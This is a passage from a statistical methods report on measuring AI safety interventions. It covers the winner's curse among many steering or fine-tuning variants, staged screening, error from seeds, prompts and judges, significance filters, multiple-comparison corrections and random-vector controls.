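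The guarantee is about which candidate wins and includes no estimate of how good that candidate is. Jamieson and Talwalkar stress that in their setting one can never verify that a candidate is the best, because nobody knows how fast the scores will settle. Their setting also differs a little from a safety screen. An extra unit of budget there usually goes to more training of the same model, whereas in a safety screen it goes to another noisy measurement. The algorithm covers both, since one can treat the running average of repeated measurements as the score that settles.

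In the running example, successive halving does well but has two weaknesses. First, a single run has an error of 6 points, so there is roughly a one-in-eight chance that the truly best of the 64 variants lands in the worse half and is eliminated in the first round. Second, the winner's final average includes the lucky early runs that kept it in. This inflation is modest if the search runs to the end, because an average of 63 runs has a reliability of 0.94, so about 6% of the winner's lead over the pool, or roughly 0.4 points, is luck. With a tenth of the budget, the inflation would be much larger.

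Several papers have shown that when an algorithm gives more runs to candidates that are doing well, the candidates' averages come out too low. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, explain how this fits with the winner's curse. A candidate with bad early luck gets no more runs, so its average stays low, while one with good early luck gets more runs and its average moves back towards its true value. The bias is therefore negative for a candidate named in advance. But picking the candidate with the highest average afterwards pushes the bias up, and so does ending the experiment because a score looks good.

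Both effects appear in the two-stage example. If the team lists the average of all runs for each of its 100 variants, the entries are about 0.7 points too low on average, but the winner's entry is 5.0 points too high. Shin and colleagues worry that the earlier results could falsely reassure practitioners, and they prove that the chosen candidate's net bias is positive for one widely studied algorithm.

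### Many variants or many runs

Successive halving requires choosing how many candidates to start with. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, call this the "n versus B/n" problem. With a budget B and n candidates, each gets B/n on average, so starting with more candidates leaves less budget for each. They argue that more budget per candidate is necessary when the scores are slow to settle or the candidates are close in quality. Their algorithm, Hyperband, avoids committing to one value of n by running successive halving several times with different values.

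It then returns the candidate with the best intermediate score from any of those searches. This is sensible when scores mostly improve with training. When the scores are noisy repeated measurements, the same rule could select a variant with one lucky run over a variant with slightly lower scores over many runs.

For a single-stage screen with normal effects and errors, the best split can be worked out directly. Let n be the number of variants, r the number of runs each, T the variance of the true effects and E the error variance of one run. Then

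advantage = κ_n × T / √(T + E/r)

inflation = κ_n × (E/r) / √(T + E/r),

where the advantage is how far the pick's true effect exceeds that of the average variant. In the running example T is 9 and E is 36. With 300 runs the team could choose any of these:

| Variants | Runs each | Pick's true advantage | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 3.9 | 15 |
| 100 | 3 | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| 30 | 10 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
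| 10 | 30 | 4.3 | 0.6 |

The widest search, with 300 variants and one run each, gives the worst pick but by far the highest score. A team that judged its search by the published score would choose this design and report about 21 points for a variant whose true effect is about 6.

Near the optimum, changing the split between variants and runs makes little difference to the quality of the pick. Testing 60 variants with five runs each gives the same 5.2-point advantage as testing 30 with ten runs each, but twice the inflation. When several splits give equally good picks, it is therefore better to test fewer variants, because the estimate will be less inflated. Simulations of plant breeding in *Resource Allocation for Maximizing Prediction Accuracy and Genetic Gain of Genomic Selection* showed a similar plateau, with equal progress for the same money from testing 167 candidate plants once and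 testing 100 twice.

The best split depends on the ratio of E to T. If the error of one run doubled to 12 points, the best split would be about 15 to 20 variants with 15 to 20 runs each. If it halved to 3 points, the best split would be 100 to 150 variants with two or three runs each. Doubling the spread between variants has the same effect on the split as halving the error. *A Systematic Narration of Some Key Concepts and Procedures in Plant Breeding* gives a formula with this behaviour, in which the optimum number of replicates rises in proportion to the ratio of error variance to genetic variance.

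The best number of variants and runs per variant also depends on how much of the budget it takes to make a variant. Setting a new steering strength uses none of it, but a new fine-tune has to be trained. In the plant simulations, when genotyping a candidate cost as much as one field test and the budget was small, the best plan shifted to 62 candidates with three tests each. In the running example, if making a variant used as much of the budget as five runs, about 20 variants with ten runs each would be best.

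Testing in stages beats all of these splits. Suppose the team spends 100 of its 300 runs on a first look at 100 variants, 150 on the best ten (15 each), and the last 50 on the winner alone. The pick's true advantage is then about 6.0 points, compared with 5.2 for the best single stage. If the team reserves the last 50 runs before it starts, they give an unbiased estimate of the winner's effect, with a standard error of 0.85 points. Spending those runs on the ten finalists instead would improve the pick by only about 0.1 points.

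Breeding programmes have long worked this way. *A Strategy To Exploit Surrogate Sire Technology in Livestock Breeding Programs* describes how plant breeders screen many individuals imprecisely at first, then test fewer of them more precisely at each later stage. *Optimum breeding strategies using genomic and phenotypic selection* calculates the expected gain for every possible allocation of the budget across stages and picks the best. A safety team could do the same with a short simulation if it has a rough idea of its noise and of how much the variants differ. It can only guess at both before the first stage, but the results of that stage let it estimate them much better.

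### Designing for the pick and the estimate together

Most of these methods optimise the pick and leave the estimate to look after itself. Xu, Qian and Gao (2025), in *MUSE*, propose a design that aims at both. They consider two treatments and a control, and choose the number of units for each so as to minimise the expected squared difference between the published effect and the true effect of the better treatment. If the published estimate is unbiased, this splits into two parts:

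squared error = (gap between treatments)² × chance of picking the wrong one + variance of the estimate.

The two parts require different allocations of data. A reliable pick requires plenty of data on both treatments, while a precise estimate requires data on the winner and the control. The formula also shows that when the treatments are nearly equal, picking the worse one does almost no harm, so the budget is better spent on precision.

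The design starts with a small pilot to estimate the gap and the noise, then allocates the remaining units to minimise this error. It chooses the winner using all the data and subtracts an estimate of the selection bias. As the budget grows, almost all the units go to the winner and the control, in proportion to their standard deviations. Safety screens can easily overlook how many runs the control needs. An effect is a difference from the untreated model, so if the winner and the untreated model are equally noisy, half of the final runs should go to the untreated model.

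Xu and colleagues tested their design on data from a 1980s Tennessee experiment on class sizes. To get a treatment with a known effect, they randomly split the pupils in regular classes into a control group and a fake treatment group, whose true effect had to be zero. When their design picked the fake treatment over a real one (a teacher's aide), the estimate was 1.625 test points too high without the bias correction and 0.632 with it.

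They also tried choosing on the pilot and estimating only on later data. The average error in the same test was 0.354 points. This method is unbiased by construction, so that error roughly indicates how much chance variation remains in these comparisons. However, its estimates had nearly twice the variance of the corrected design's, and it picked the real treatment 73.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for the corrected design. Dividing the units equally picked the real treatment most often, at 83.6%.

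The gain over plain staging is thus moderate, and it depends on a bias correction that assumes normal data and uses an estimated gap. Xu and colleagues work out the design for only two treatments and leave larger numbers to future research, because each added treatment makes the best allocation harder to find. The design could help a team decide between two finalists, but it can't yet help with the first cut from 100 variants to ten.

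## What varies between runs: seeds, test items and judges

The running example treats a run's error as a single quantity of 6 points that shrinks whenever the team adds runs. This is right only if every run draws each source of error afresh. A team that runs a variant ten times often changes the seed but keeps the same prompts, judge and measurement of the untreated model, so some of the same errors recur in all ten runs.

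### Five sources of error

A measured effect can differ from the true effect for five reasons. Fine-tuning results depend on the training seed, which sets things like the order of the examples. The model samples its answers at random, so it may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. The test items are a small selection from all the prompts that matter, and may by chance suit one variant. The judge model has its own threshold for what counts as harmful. Finally, the effect is measured against the untreated model, whose score has errors too.

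Suppose a team trains a variant with s seeds, tests each trained model on the same n items with k answers per item, and averages the verdicts of j judges. If we ignore interactions between the parts,

error variance = R/s + A/(s × n × k) + I/n + J/j + B.

Here R is the variance between training runs, A the variance between answers to the same prompt, I the variance of the variant's effect across prompts, J the variance between judges, and B the error variance of the baseline. More seeds shrink only the first two terms. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so R is zero for a steering vector unless the seed also affects how researchers build the vector. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a longer formula of this kind that includes interactions.

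In the running example, suppose the 6-point error combines 4.5 points of run-to-run noise (the first two terms) with 4 points from the choice of test items. Variances add, so the total is √(4.5² + 4²), or about 6.0 points. Averaging ten seeds on the same items would reduce the error to √(4.5²/10 + 4²), or about 4.2 points. Averaging ten seeds with new items each time would reduce it to 1.9 points.

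The ten scores would also look more precise than they are. Their standard deviation would be 4.5 points, which gives a standard error of 1.4 for their mean. A 95% confidence interval built from that standard error would contain the true effect only about half the time.

The best of 100 single runs overstated its true effect by 13.5 points on average, and each source of error contributes to this inflation in proportion to its variance. If the error from the choice of test items is specific to each variant, it accounts for 16/36 of the inflation, or 6 points. In that case, retesting the winner with new seeds on the old items will lower its score from 18.8 to about 11.4, but adding more seeds won't bring it any closer to the true effect of 5.4.

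### One baseline for every variant

If a variant and the untreated model are equally noisy, each contributes 18 of the error variance of 36, equivalent to a standard deviation of 4.2 points. Suppose the team measures the untreated model once and compares all 100 variants with that score. If that score makes the untreated model look 4 points more harmful than it is, all 100 effects will be 4 points too high. The ranking stays the same because every effect contains the same error.

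Like any shared error, the baseline error doesn't add to the winner's curse, but a team runs its screen only once, so the error has no chance to average out. The average variant in the example has a true benefit of 2 points, and a baseline error of 4.2 points could make it look harmful or three times as good as it is. Testing more variants or running the winner with more seeds doesn't reduce this error. A confirmation test that reuses the old baseline score will repeat the error in full.

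A few more runs of the untreated model can greatly reduce the baseline error. For a fixed total number of runs, the error of each effect is smallest when the untreated model gets √K times as many runs as each of the K variants. With 100 variants run once each, that means ten baseline runs. If those runs are independent, the nine extra runs reduce the baseline error from 4.2 points to 1.3.

Easy prompts or a lenient judge raise the scores of both the treated and untreated models, so these errors largely cancel when the team compares the two, unless it takes its baseline from another paper that used different prompts or a different judge.

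### How much the training seed matters

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two harmless instruction datasets. They repeated each fine-tune with five seeds, saved the model after each of five passes through the data, and measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each saved model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a Llama model after four passes, this share ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed.

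If the errors are normally distributed, a range of 9 points among five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. Random sampling of answers to 440 prompts could produce a standard deviation of at most 2. This was the widest of many ranges, so the typical spread was smaller. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, so the main finding didn't depend on the seed. Llama models were more harmful on average at a higher sampling temperature, which makes answers more random, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher with one seed might have concluded the opposite.

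A much larger study, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), separates the seed of safety training from the seed of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. The researchers started with 1-billion-parameter models pretrained on 25 datasets, with three seeds per dataset. They gave each model the same safety training twice, with different seeds, which made 150 models. They then collected 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

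The dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in how often the models failed, the pretraining run for 32% and the seed of the safety training for 19%, all with wide margins of error. A single model's failure rate estimated its dataset's average with a standard error of 3.44 points, about as large as the true spread between datasets. When Chang and colleagues compared two datasets using one model from each, they ranked them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models per dataset.

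With three pretraining runs per dataset, the standard error fell to 1.99 points. Repeating only the safety training would help much less. If we split the 3.44 points in the proportions above, three safety-training seeds on one pretrained model would leave an error of about 3.0 points. Variation between pretraining runs matters to a researcher who claims that a training method works on models in general, but not to a developer who wants to protect one particular model.

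The safety-training seed had little effect on which prompts the model failed on. Between two models that differed only in that seed, failure rates on individual prompts correlated at 0.984 after correction for sampling noise. With a different pretraining run, the correlation fell to 0.811.

Small differences between variants can easily change sign from seed to seed. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) tested a staged rule for choosing among 64 training settings for image classifiers. The rule shortlisted 16 settings by ordinary validation, then picked the one that performed most evenly across types of images. Zaveri trained this pick and the ordinary validation winner with the same five seeds. The difference between them changed sign across seeds in 11 of 14 tasks, and in 10 of 12 for a related rule. The median standard deviation between seeds was 2.25 points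 on one dataset and 1.17 on the other.

If two settings were exactly equal, the same one would score higher on all five seeds only 1 time in 16. Zaveri's results are close to that rate, and the staged rule's average advantage was 0.1 points. The results therefore mostly show that the differences between settings were small compared with the noise between seeds, as they also are in a screen of similar variants.

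Some effects appear under one seed but not another. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows fine-tuning on a narrow task. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models for it and found it consistently across seeds in only two, both among the largest.

The seed matters much more on some tasks than on others. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.07 points on a task about duplicate questions and 18 points on one about logical entailment. (The paper calls these figures variances, but its formula takes the square root.) The size of the training set explained only a little of the difference, so a team can't assume that seed noise measured on another task applies to the task it is using.

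The few seed checks on steering vectors are fairly reassuring. *Topological Steering* (2026) reran its selected configuration with five seeds. Its gain over a standard steering vector, on a score for how well it separates refusals, ranged from 0.0075 to 0.0127. Since only the seed changed, this rules out a lucky seed but not a lucky choice of test items. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that a second seed recovered broadly similar concepts, though their number and level of detail varied.

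### Refusals that change from one answer to the next

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured the noise from sampling answers without retraining. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful prompts with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the percentage of prompts whose five answers did not all get the same label.

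| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

At temperature 0 a model always outputs its most likely next word, so repeated runs should give identical answers. Larsen attributes the remaining flips to small rounding differences in the hardware and to inconsistency in the judge.

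Flips in opposite directions partly cancel, so the error in an average over many prompts is much smaller than these percentages. Even the highest rate in the table, 23.6%, implies an error of at most about 2.5 points in a refusal rate measured with one answer to each of 100 prompts, and below 1 point on all 876 prompts. The noise may also be smaller in stronger models. *CyclicJudge* (2026), a paper on reducing judge bias, found that more capable models varied less in their answers to the same prompt.

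Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise, for example by testing everything at temperature 0. This changes the behaviour under test, and it can turn noise that a team could average away into noise that it can't. Suppose a model refuses some prompts 60% of the time and others 40%. At temperature 0, it might always refuse the first kind and never the second, so the score would depend more on which prompts the team chose.

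Miller recommends sampling several answers per prompt instead. If the prompts' refusal rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, sampling two answers per prompt rather than one cuts the error variance of the average by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. The reduction can't exceed two thirds, however many answers are sampled, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of prompts.

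### Luck with the test items

Repeated runs on the same items can't show how much the scores depend on which items were chosen. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates this with two models that answer the same 100 true-or-false questions and never change their answers. One gets 50 right and the other 52. Rerunning the test would give the same scores, but the order could easily reverse on another 100 questions.

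Whether the choice of test items counts as a source of error depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of population accuracy have wider error bars, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the population. A claim that a safety intervention works is nearly always about the population.

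Teams can reduce item noise without writing new prompts by comparing the variant and the untreated model prompt by prompt. Miller gives the standard error (SE) of such a paired difference as

SE of difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂),

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual prompts. If each score has a standard error of 5 points, the difference has one of 7.1 points when the two models answer separate sets of prompts. On the same prompts it falls to 5 points with a correlation of 0.5, and to 3.2 points with one of 0.8.

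Wang measured the gain from pairing on real benchmarks. Without pairing, two typical models had to differ by 11 points on a 164-problem coding test for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing reduced this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per problem reduced it to between 2 and 4. After pairing, sampling noise was larger than item noise in most of the benchmarks. This is more favourable than the running example, where the two kinds of noise are almost equal.

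*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested steering on 40 multiple-choice datasets and found that its effect varied widely from prompt to prompt. In several datasets, steering shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction on almost half of the prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also found large variation between prompts, but seven vectors built from different types of prompt had highly correlated effects. This suggests that the variation depends more on the test items than on how researchers build the vector.

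Two interventions can both raise the share of safe answers by 10 points but have different standard errors. Suppose one makes the model safer on 10% of prompts and changes nothing else, while the other makes it safer on 45% of prompts and less safe on 35%. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 3 points for the first effect and about 9 for the second.

Standard errors need a further adjustment when prompts are related. Miller calls questions about the same text a cluster and shows how to compute standard errors that account for similarity within clusters. On one reading test, with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the adjusted standard error was three times the unadjusted one. Safety tests often have the same structure. In Chang and colleagues' study, one set of 1,212 jailbreak prompts contained only 300 different harmful requests, so it provided less information than 1,212 unrelated prompts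 would have.

*evalci* (2026) describes a program that makes paired and clustered comparisons, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's formulas from two models to many. For a fine-tune, a team needs both a standard error over prompts, which measures variation due to the choice of test items, and a standard deviation over seeds, which measures variation between training runs.

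### Judges who disagree

Messing examined a safety benchmark with 141 answers from four models and three judge models. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the overall score, and disagreements about particular answers for another 16.7%. Variation between repeated calls with identical settings accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings of the judging instructions would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the original cost. Adding two more wordings and eight repetitions would cut it by another 5% at 120 times the original cost.

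These figures concern the safety score itself. A screen is less affected by a judge's strictness because it measures the difference between the variant's score and the untreated model's. If the judge is equally strict with both, its strictness largely cancels out. A judge can still distort the comparison by favouring particular variants, perhaps because it misreads their style of answer.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this kind of favouritism for general quality scores, using 42 combinations of a model and a prompt setup. With one judge, the reliability of the scores has a ceiling:

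highest possible reliability = S / (S + D),

where S is the variance between the systems' true scores and D is the variance from judges disagreeing about which systems are better. The number of test items does not appear in the formula. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the ceiling was about 0.80 with current judge models. By the earlier formula for the winner's lead, a fifth of that lead would then disappear under a different judge, even with unlimited test items. New seeds and new prompts scored by the same judge would not reveal it.

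The ceiling could be lower in a safety screen, because variants of one intervention tend to differ less than 42 systems do, or higher, because judges may agree more about whether a model refused than about how good an answer is. When Anand had the judges choose the better of two answers instead of scoring each alone, the ceiling rose to 0.986. But the answer shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often, so a team using this method should show every pair in both orders.

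### What three seeds can show

Three seeds are enough to confirm a large effect. If a variant takes a model from 24% to 98% with all three seeds, as in the steering example from Hundia and colleagues, the seed does not explain the gain. Three seeds are weak evidence for smaller effects, because a variant with no effect has a one-in-eight chance of showing a gain with all three. About 12 of 100 such variants would do so.

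Three seeds also give a poor estimate of the noise. In more than a fifth of cases, the standard deviation of three scores is less than half the true value. A 95% interval that accounts for this extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean, compared with 1.2 for five seeds and 0.7 for ten. If the standard deviation between runs is 4.5 points, that is about 11 points for three seeds, 5.6 for five and 3.2 for ten, before adding any error from the items, the judge or the baseline. Occasional failures are also easy to miss. If a training method fails in one run out of five, there is about a 50% chance that all three seeds will succeed.

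Current guidance doesn't specify how many seeds to use. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends running several trials per item, calculating how many items the test needs, checking the judge against human labels, and reporting error bars. It also recommends keeping the items for the final test separate from those used for tuning. But it mainly covers capability tests and leaves out tests of safeguards and of how models tend to behave, which include most of the measures in a safety screen. Practice falls short of even this general advice. In Anand's audit of 628 papers, fewer than one in four stated whether the researchers had run their evaluation more than once.

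A screen can estimate noise better than a study of a single intervention can, because it can pool data across variants. If the team runs each of its 100 variants with two seeds, each pair of scores gives a very poor estimate of the run-to-run noise. Together, the 100 pairs estimate it to within about 14%, provided that the noise is similar for all variants.

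## Pass marks, significance tests and multiple comparisons

A pass mark can inflate a result even when only one variant is tested. Suppose a variant in the running example has a true effect of 8 points, and the team keeps it only if a single run shows a significant benefit in a one-sided 5% test, which a useless variant would pass 5% of the time. With an error of 6 points per run, the pass mark is 1.645 × 6, or 9.9 points, so the variant passes only when the run overstates its effect by at least 1.9 points. That happens 38% of the time, and the passing runs average about 14 points.

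For normal errors,

average passing measurement = θ + e × φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)), where a = (c − θ)/e.

Here θ is the true effect, e the standard deviation of the error, c the pass mark, and φ and Φ the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The further the true effect lies below the pass mark, the larger the inflation. A variant with a true effect of 2 points, the average for the pool, passes 9% of the time, and its measured effect when it passes averages 12.7 points, more than six times the true effect. A rule such as "keep anything that gains 10 points" inflates estimates in the same way as a significance test.

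Statisticians call this the significance filter. Van Zwet and Cator (2020) prove in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* that, for normal, unbiased estimates, the average overstatement is always positive. It grows with the standard error and the strictness of the threshold, and shrinks as the true effect grows. They also plotted more than a million results from medical papers and found conspicuously few that were not significant at the 5% level. Journals contribute to this, but readers can also apply the filter themselves if they look through a complete table of results and remember only the significant rows.

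### Power and the exaggeration ratio

A study's power is the probability that it gives a significant result if the true effect has a given size. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, recommend calculating two more quantities. The exaggeration ratio, or Type M error (M for magnitude), is the average absolute value of the significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect. The Type S error rate (S for sign) is the share of significant estimates that point in the wrong direction.

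The exaggeration ratio is only 1.12 with 80% power and about 1.4 with 50% power, but it rises quickly as power falls further. Tanboga (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial*, cites a case from Gelman and Carlin with 6% power, where significant estimates were 9.7 times too large on average and 24% had the wrong sign. A true effect of about a quarter of a standard error gives similar figures. In the running example, this is a variant worth 1.5 points, tested with one run. To pass a two-sided 5% test, the run must show a change of at least 11.8 points, so even the smallest passing estimate is nearly eight times the true effect.

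Gelman and Carlin also apply the method to a published claim that attractive parents have more daughters. The study reported a difference of 8 percentage points with a standard error of 3.3, so only differences above about 6.5 points could have been significant. Other research on birth ratios suggested the true difference was well under 1 point. Even if it were a full point, a significant estimate would be eight times too large on average and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time. The study's nearly 3,000 participants were far too few for an effect that small.

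*Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (Altoè, Bertoldo and colleagues, 2019) explains why a significant result from a weak study is not more impressive for having reached significance despite the odds. In its example, two groups of 33 people truly differ by 0.20 standard deviations, but a difference has to exceed 0.49 to be significant. The power is 13% and the exaggeration ratio is 3.11. The paper also cites a large replication project in psychology in which the original effects averaged 0.403 and the repeats 0.197, a fall that the significance filter could partly explain.

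The calculation needs a plausible true effect. Gelman and Carlin insist that it should come from outside the study, because the study's own significant estimate is likely to be too high. An outside estimate is often hard to find for a single experiment, but it is easier to find in a screen, because the other variants show what effects are typical.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that the two quantities help neither with designing studies nor with interpreting results, and recommends testing against a minimum effect instead of zero. That is a good way to decide whether a variant is worth using, but it doesn't correct the overestimate for variants that pass. If the team required significant evidence of a benefit above 4 points, the pass mark would rise to 13.9, and the estimate for the variant worth 8 points would average 17 when it passed.

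### What the corrections promise

If all 100 variants were useless, about five would still pass a 5% test, and the chance that at least one passed would be over 99%. Testing one variant repeatedly as results come in also adds false positives. Multiple-comparison corrections limit false positives across a set of tests, and the main ones differ in which error rate they control.

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. The Bonferroni correction keeps this rate at or below 5% by dividing the 5% among the tests. With 100 variants, each must be significant at the 0.05% level, which puts the pass mark at 19.7 points. Holm's method also keeps the rate at or below 5% and is never stricter than Bonferroni. It ranks the variants from smallest to largest p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the variant had no effect. The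 smallest p-value must be below 5%/100, the next below 5%/99, and so on. Once a variant misses its threshold, it and all those after it fail.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure ranks the p-values of the 100 variants and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is no more than 5% × k/100. The variants with the k smallest p-values pass. This limits the false discovery rate to 5%, and usually passes more real effects than Holm's method but also more false positives. It suits an early stage whose survivors will be tested again, while a claim that one particular variant works requires controlling the family-wise rate. The 5% limit applies to the whole list of passing variants, averaged over many screens, and not to a few entries picked from it later.

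Bonferroni and Holm corrections are valid however the tests are correlated. Benjamini-Hochberg's standard guarantee requires independent tests or certain kinds of positive correlation. All three need correct p-values. If a team calculates its p-values from seed noise alone, ignoring error from its baseline or its choice of prompts, it will get too many false positives even after correction.

The team must also decide which tests to correct for. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports a steering experiment on the OLMo model with six strengths and 100 matched seeds per condition. At one strength, the 95% intervals for steering in both directions excluded zero, but the Holm-adjusted p-values were both 0.0549, so neither effect met the study's criterion. The correction covered only the tests within each strength, and the paper calls the full sweep descriptive. A team that reports the best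 of the six strengths should correct for all six. If a team tests 100 variants and retests ten, it can't correct for only ten if its p-values use data from the first stage.

### Fewer false positives, larger exaggeration

In the running example, about a quarter of the variants make the model less safe. These harmful variants make up about 6% of those that pass the 5% test on one run, and between 1% and 2% of those that pass the Bonferroni test, so the correction does reduce false positives. But the variant truly worth 8 points passes the Bonferroni test only 2.5% of the time, and when it does, its average measurement is about 22 points, compared with 14 under the 5% test. Van Zwet and Cator warn that corrections for multiple comparisons, and proposals for stricter significance thresholds, aggravate the winner's curse in this way.

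The table gives averages for the whole pool. The last four columns are in points, apart from the number that pass.

| Runs per variant | Test | Variants that pass | Measured effect | True effect | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5%, uncorrected | 12 | 13.2 | 4.2 | 8.9 |
| 1 | Bonferroni | 0.4 | 21.8 | 6.0 | 15.8 |
| 4 | 5%, uncorrected | 24 | 7.4 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| 4 | Benjamini-Hochberg | about 8 | 9.9 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
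| 4 | Bonferroni | 3 | 11.5 | 6.8 | 4.8 |

Stricter tests select better variants and exaggerate them more. Extra runs let more variants pass and, as before, reduce the inflation.

A team that publishes its winner only if it passes the Bonferroni test would publish after about a third of its screens. The published winners' true effects would average 6.0 points instead of 5.4, but their published figures would average 22 instead of 18.8. The test helps to decide whether the variant works, but the team needs a different estimate for the size of the effect.

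Confidence intervals have the same problem. Van Zwet and Cator prove that when power is 50% or less, the usual interval around a significant result contains the true effect less often than its nominal rate. For the 8-point variant under the Bonferroni test, the interval almost never contains the true effect. The 95% interval extends 11.8 points either side of the measurement, and the measurement must be at least 19.7 to pass, so nearly every interval lies entirely above 8.

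Adjusting intervals for selection solves part of the problem. Benjamini and Yekutieli proposed a method in 2005 in which a team that selects R of K variants replaces each 95% interval with one at the level 1 − 0.05 × R/K. If the estimates are independent and the selection rule is simple, at most 5% of the selected intervals then miss the true effect on average. A team that reports one winner out of 100 would need a 99.95% interval, which extends 20.9 points either side of the estimate. For a winner measured at 18.8 points, the interval would run from about −2 to 40. It would include the typical winner's true effect of 5.4, but it would still be centred on 18.8.

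Another kind of interval, the conditional interval, accounts directly for the fact that the measurement had to pass. Suppose a variant measures 22 points in one run and passes the Bonferroni test. The usual 95% interval is 10 to 34 points, while the conditional one is about −37 to +32. It is so wide because, once we know the variant passed, a measurement just above the pass mark adds little information about its effect. An effect of −37 points is implausible given how similar the other variants are, but the interval doesn't take them into account.

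### Random vectors as a comparison group

A significance test against zero shows at most that a steering vector has some effect. Researchers usually want to claim more, for instance that a vector built from honest and dishonest answers works because it represents honesty. But adding almost any vector can disturb a model. In the OLMo experiment, a single random direction lowered the measured behaviour, relative to no steering, by 6.6 points at one strength and 7.8 at another, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. The intended vector moved the behaviour 18 to 34 points further than the random one at those strengths, so it did more than disturb the model. However, the paper describes one random direction as a limited control.

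A steering vector that researchers found by searching needs to be compared with the best of equally many random or unrelated vectors, rather than with their average. Suppose a team has 100 candidate vectors whose concepts are irrelevant, so that 100 random vectors would have the same mix of true effects and the same noise. The best candidate measures 18.8 points and the average random vector measures 2. The apparent advantage of 16.8 points comes entirely from the search, because the best of 100 random vectors would also measure 18.8.

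If the intended vector was tuned by searching over layers and strengths, each random vector should get the same search. Hundia and colleagues' full sweep has 110 settings per behaviour, so each random vector would be tried at all 110 and keep its best score. With 19 random vectors, an intended vector that beats all their best scores has a p-value of 1/20, or 5%. This would take 2,090 extra runs per behaviour, so a team might prefer to search fewer settings.

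This comparison is still needed when the winner is tested on fresh data. In the running example, new runs would correctly show that the winner is worth 5.4 points, which is 3.4 more than the average variant. But 100 random vectors with the same mix of effects would also produce a winner worth 5.4. A claim about why a vector works therefore needs controls that went through the same search, even if fresh data have shown that it works.

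In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) carried out a careful version of the test on a single vector, meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear). They compared the vector's average effect with those of 320 draws from each of three families: random directions, directions within the eight main dimensions along which the activations vary, and vectors built from the same pairs of texts as the original but with a coin flip deciding which text in each pair counted as positive. They adjusted the strength of every vector until all of them disturbed the model's output on neutral text by the same amount, without using behaviour scores.

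None of the draws from the first two families beat the intended vector, but four of the coin-flip vectors did. Each family's p-value is (k + 1)/321, where k is the number of draws that did at least as well as the intended vector. That gives 1/321 for the first two families and 5/321, or 0.0156, for the third. Holm's method multiplies the smallest of the three p-values by three, which gives 0.0093, just under the preregistered limit of 0.01. It leaves the largest p-value unchanged, but 0.0156 is above the limit, so the vector failed the coin-flip comparison. An earlier plan with 100 draws could not have succeeded, because the smallest possible adjusted p-value would have been 3/101, or about 0.03.

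The failure is hard to interpret because the comparison group contained near-copies of the intended vector. All four winning vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the intended one, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 (1 means identical directions), and a quarter of the coin-flip vectors had a cosine above 0.5. Luo and colleagues kept the negative verdict but recommend reporting how closely the controls align with the intended vector. Random directions have the opposite weakness, since in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly all of them are almost at right angles to the intended vector.

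### The bookshelf vector on GLM-5

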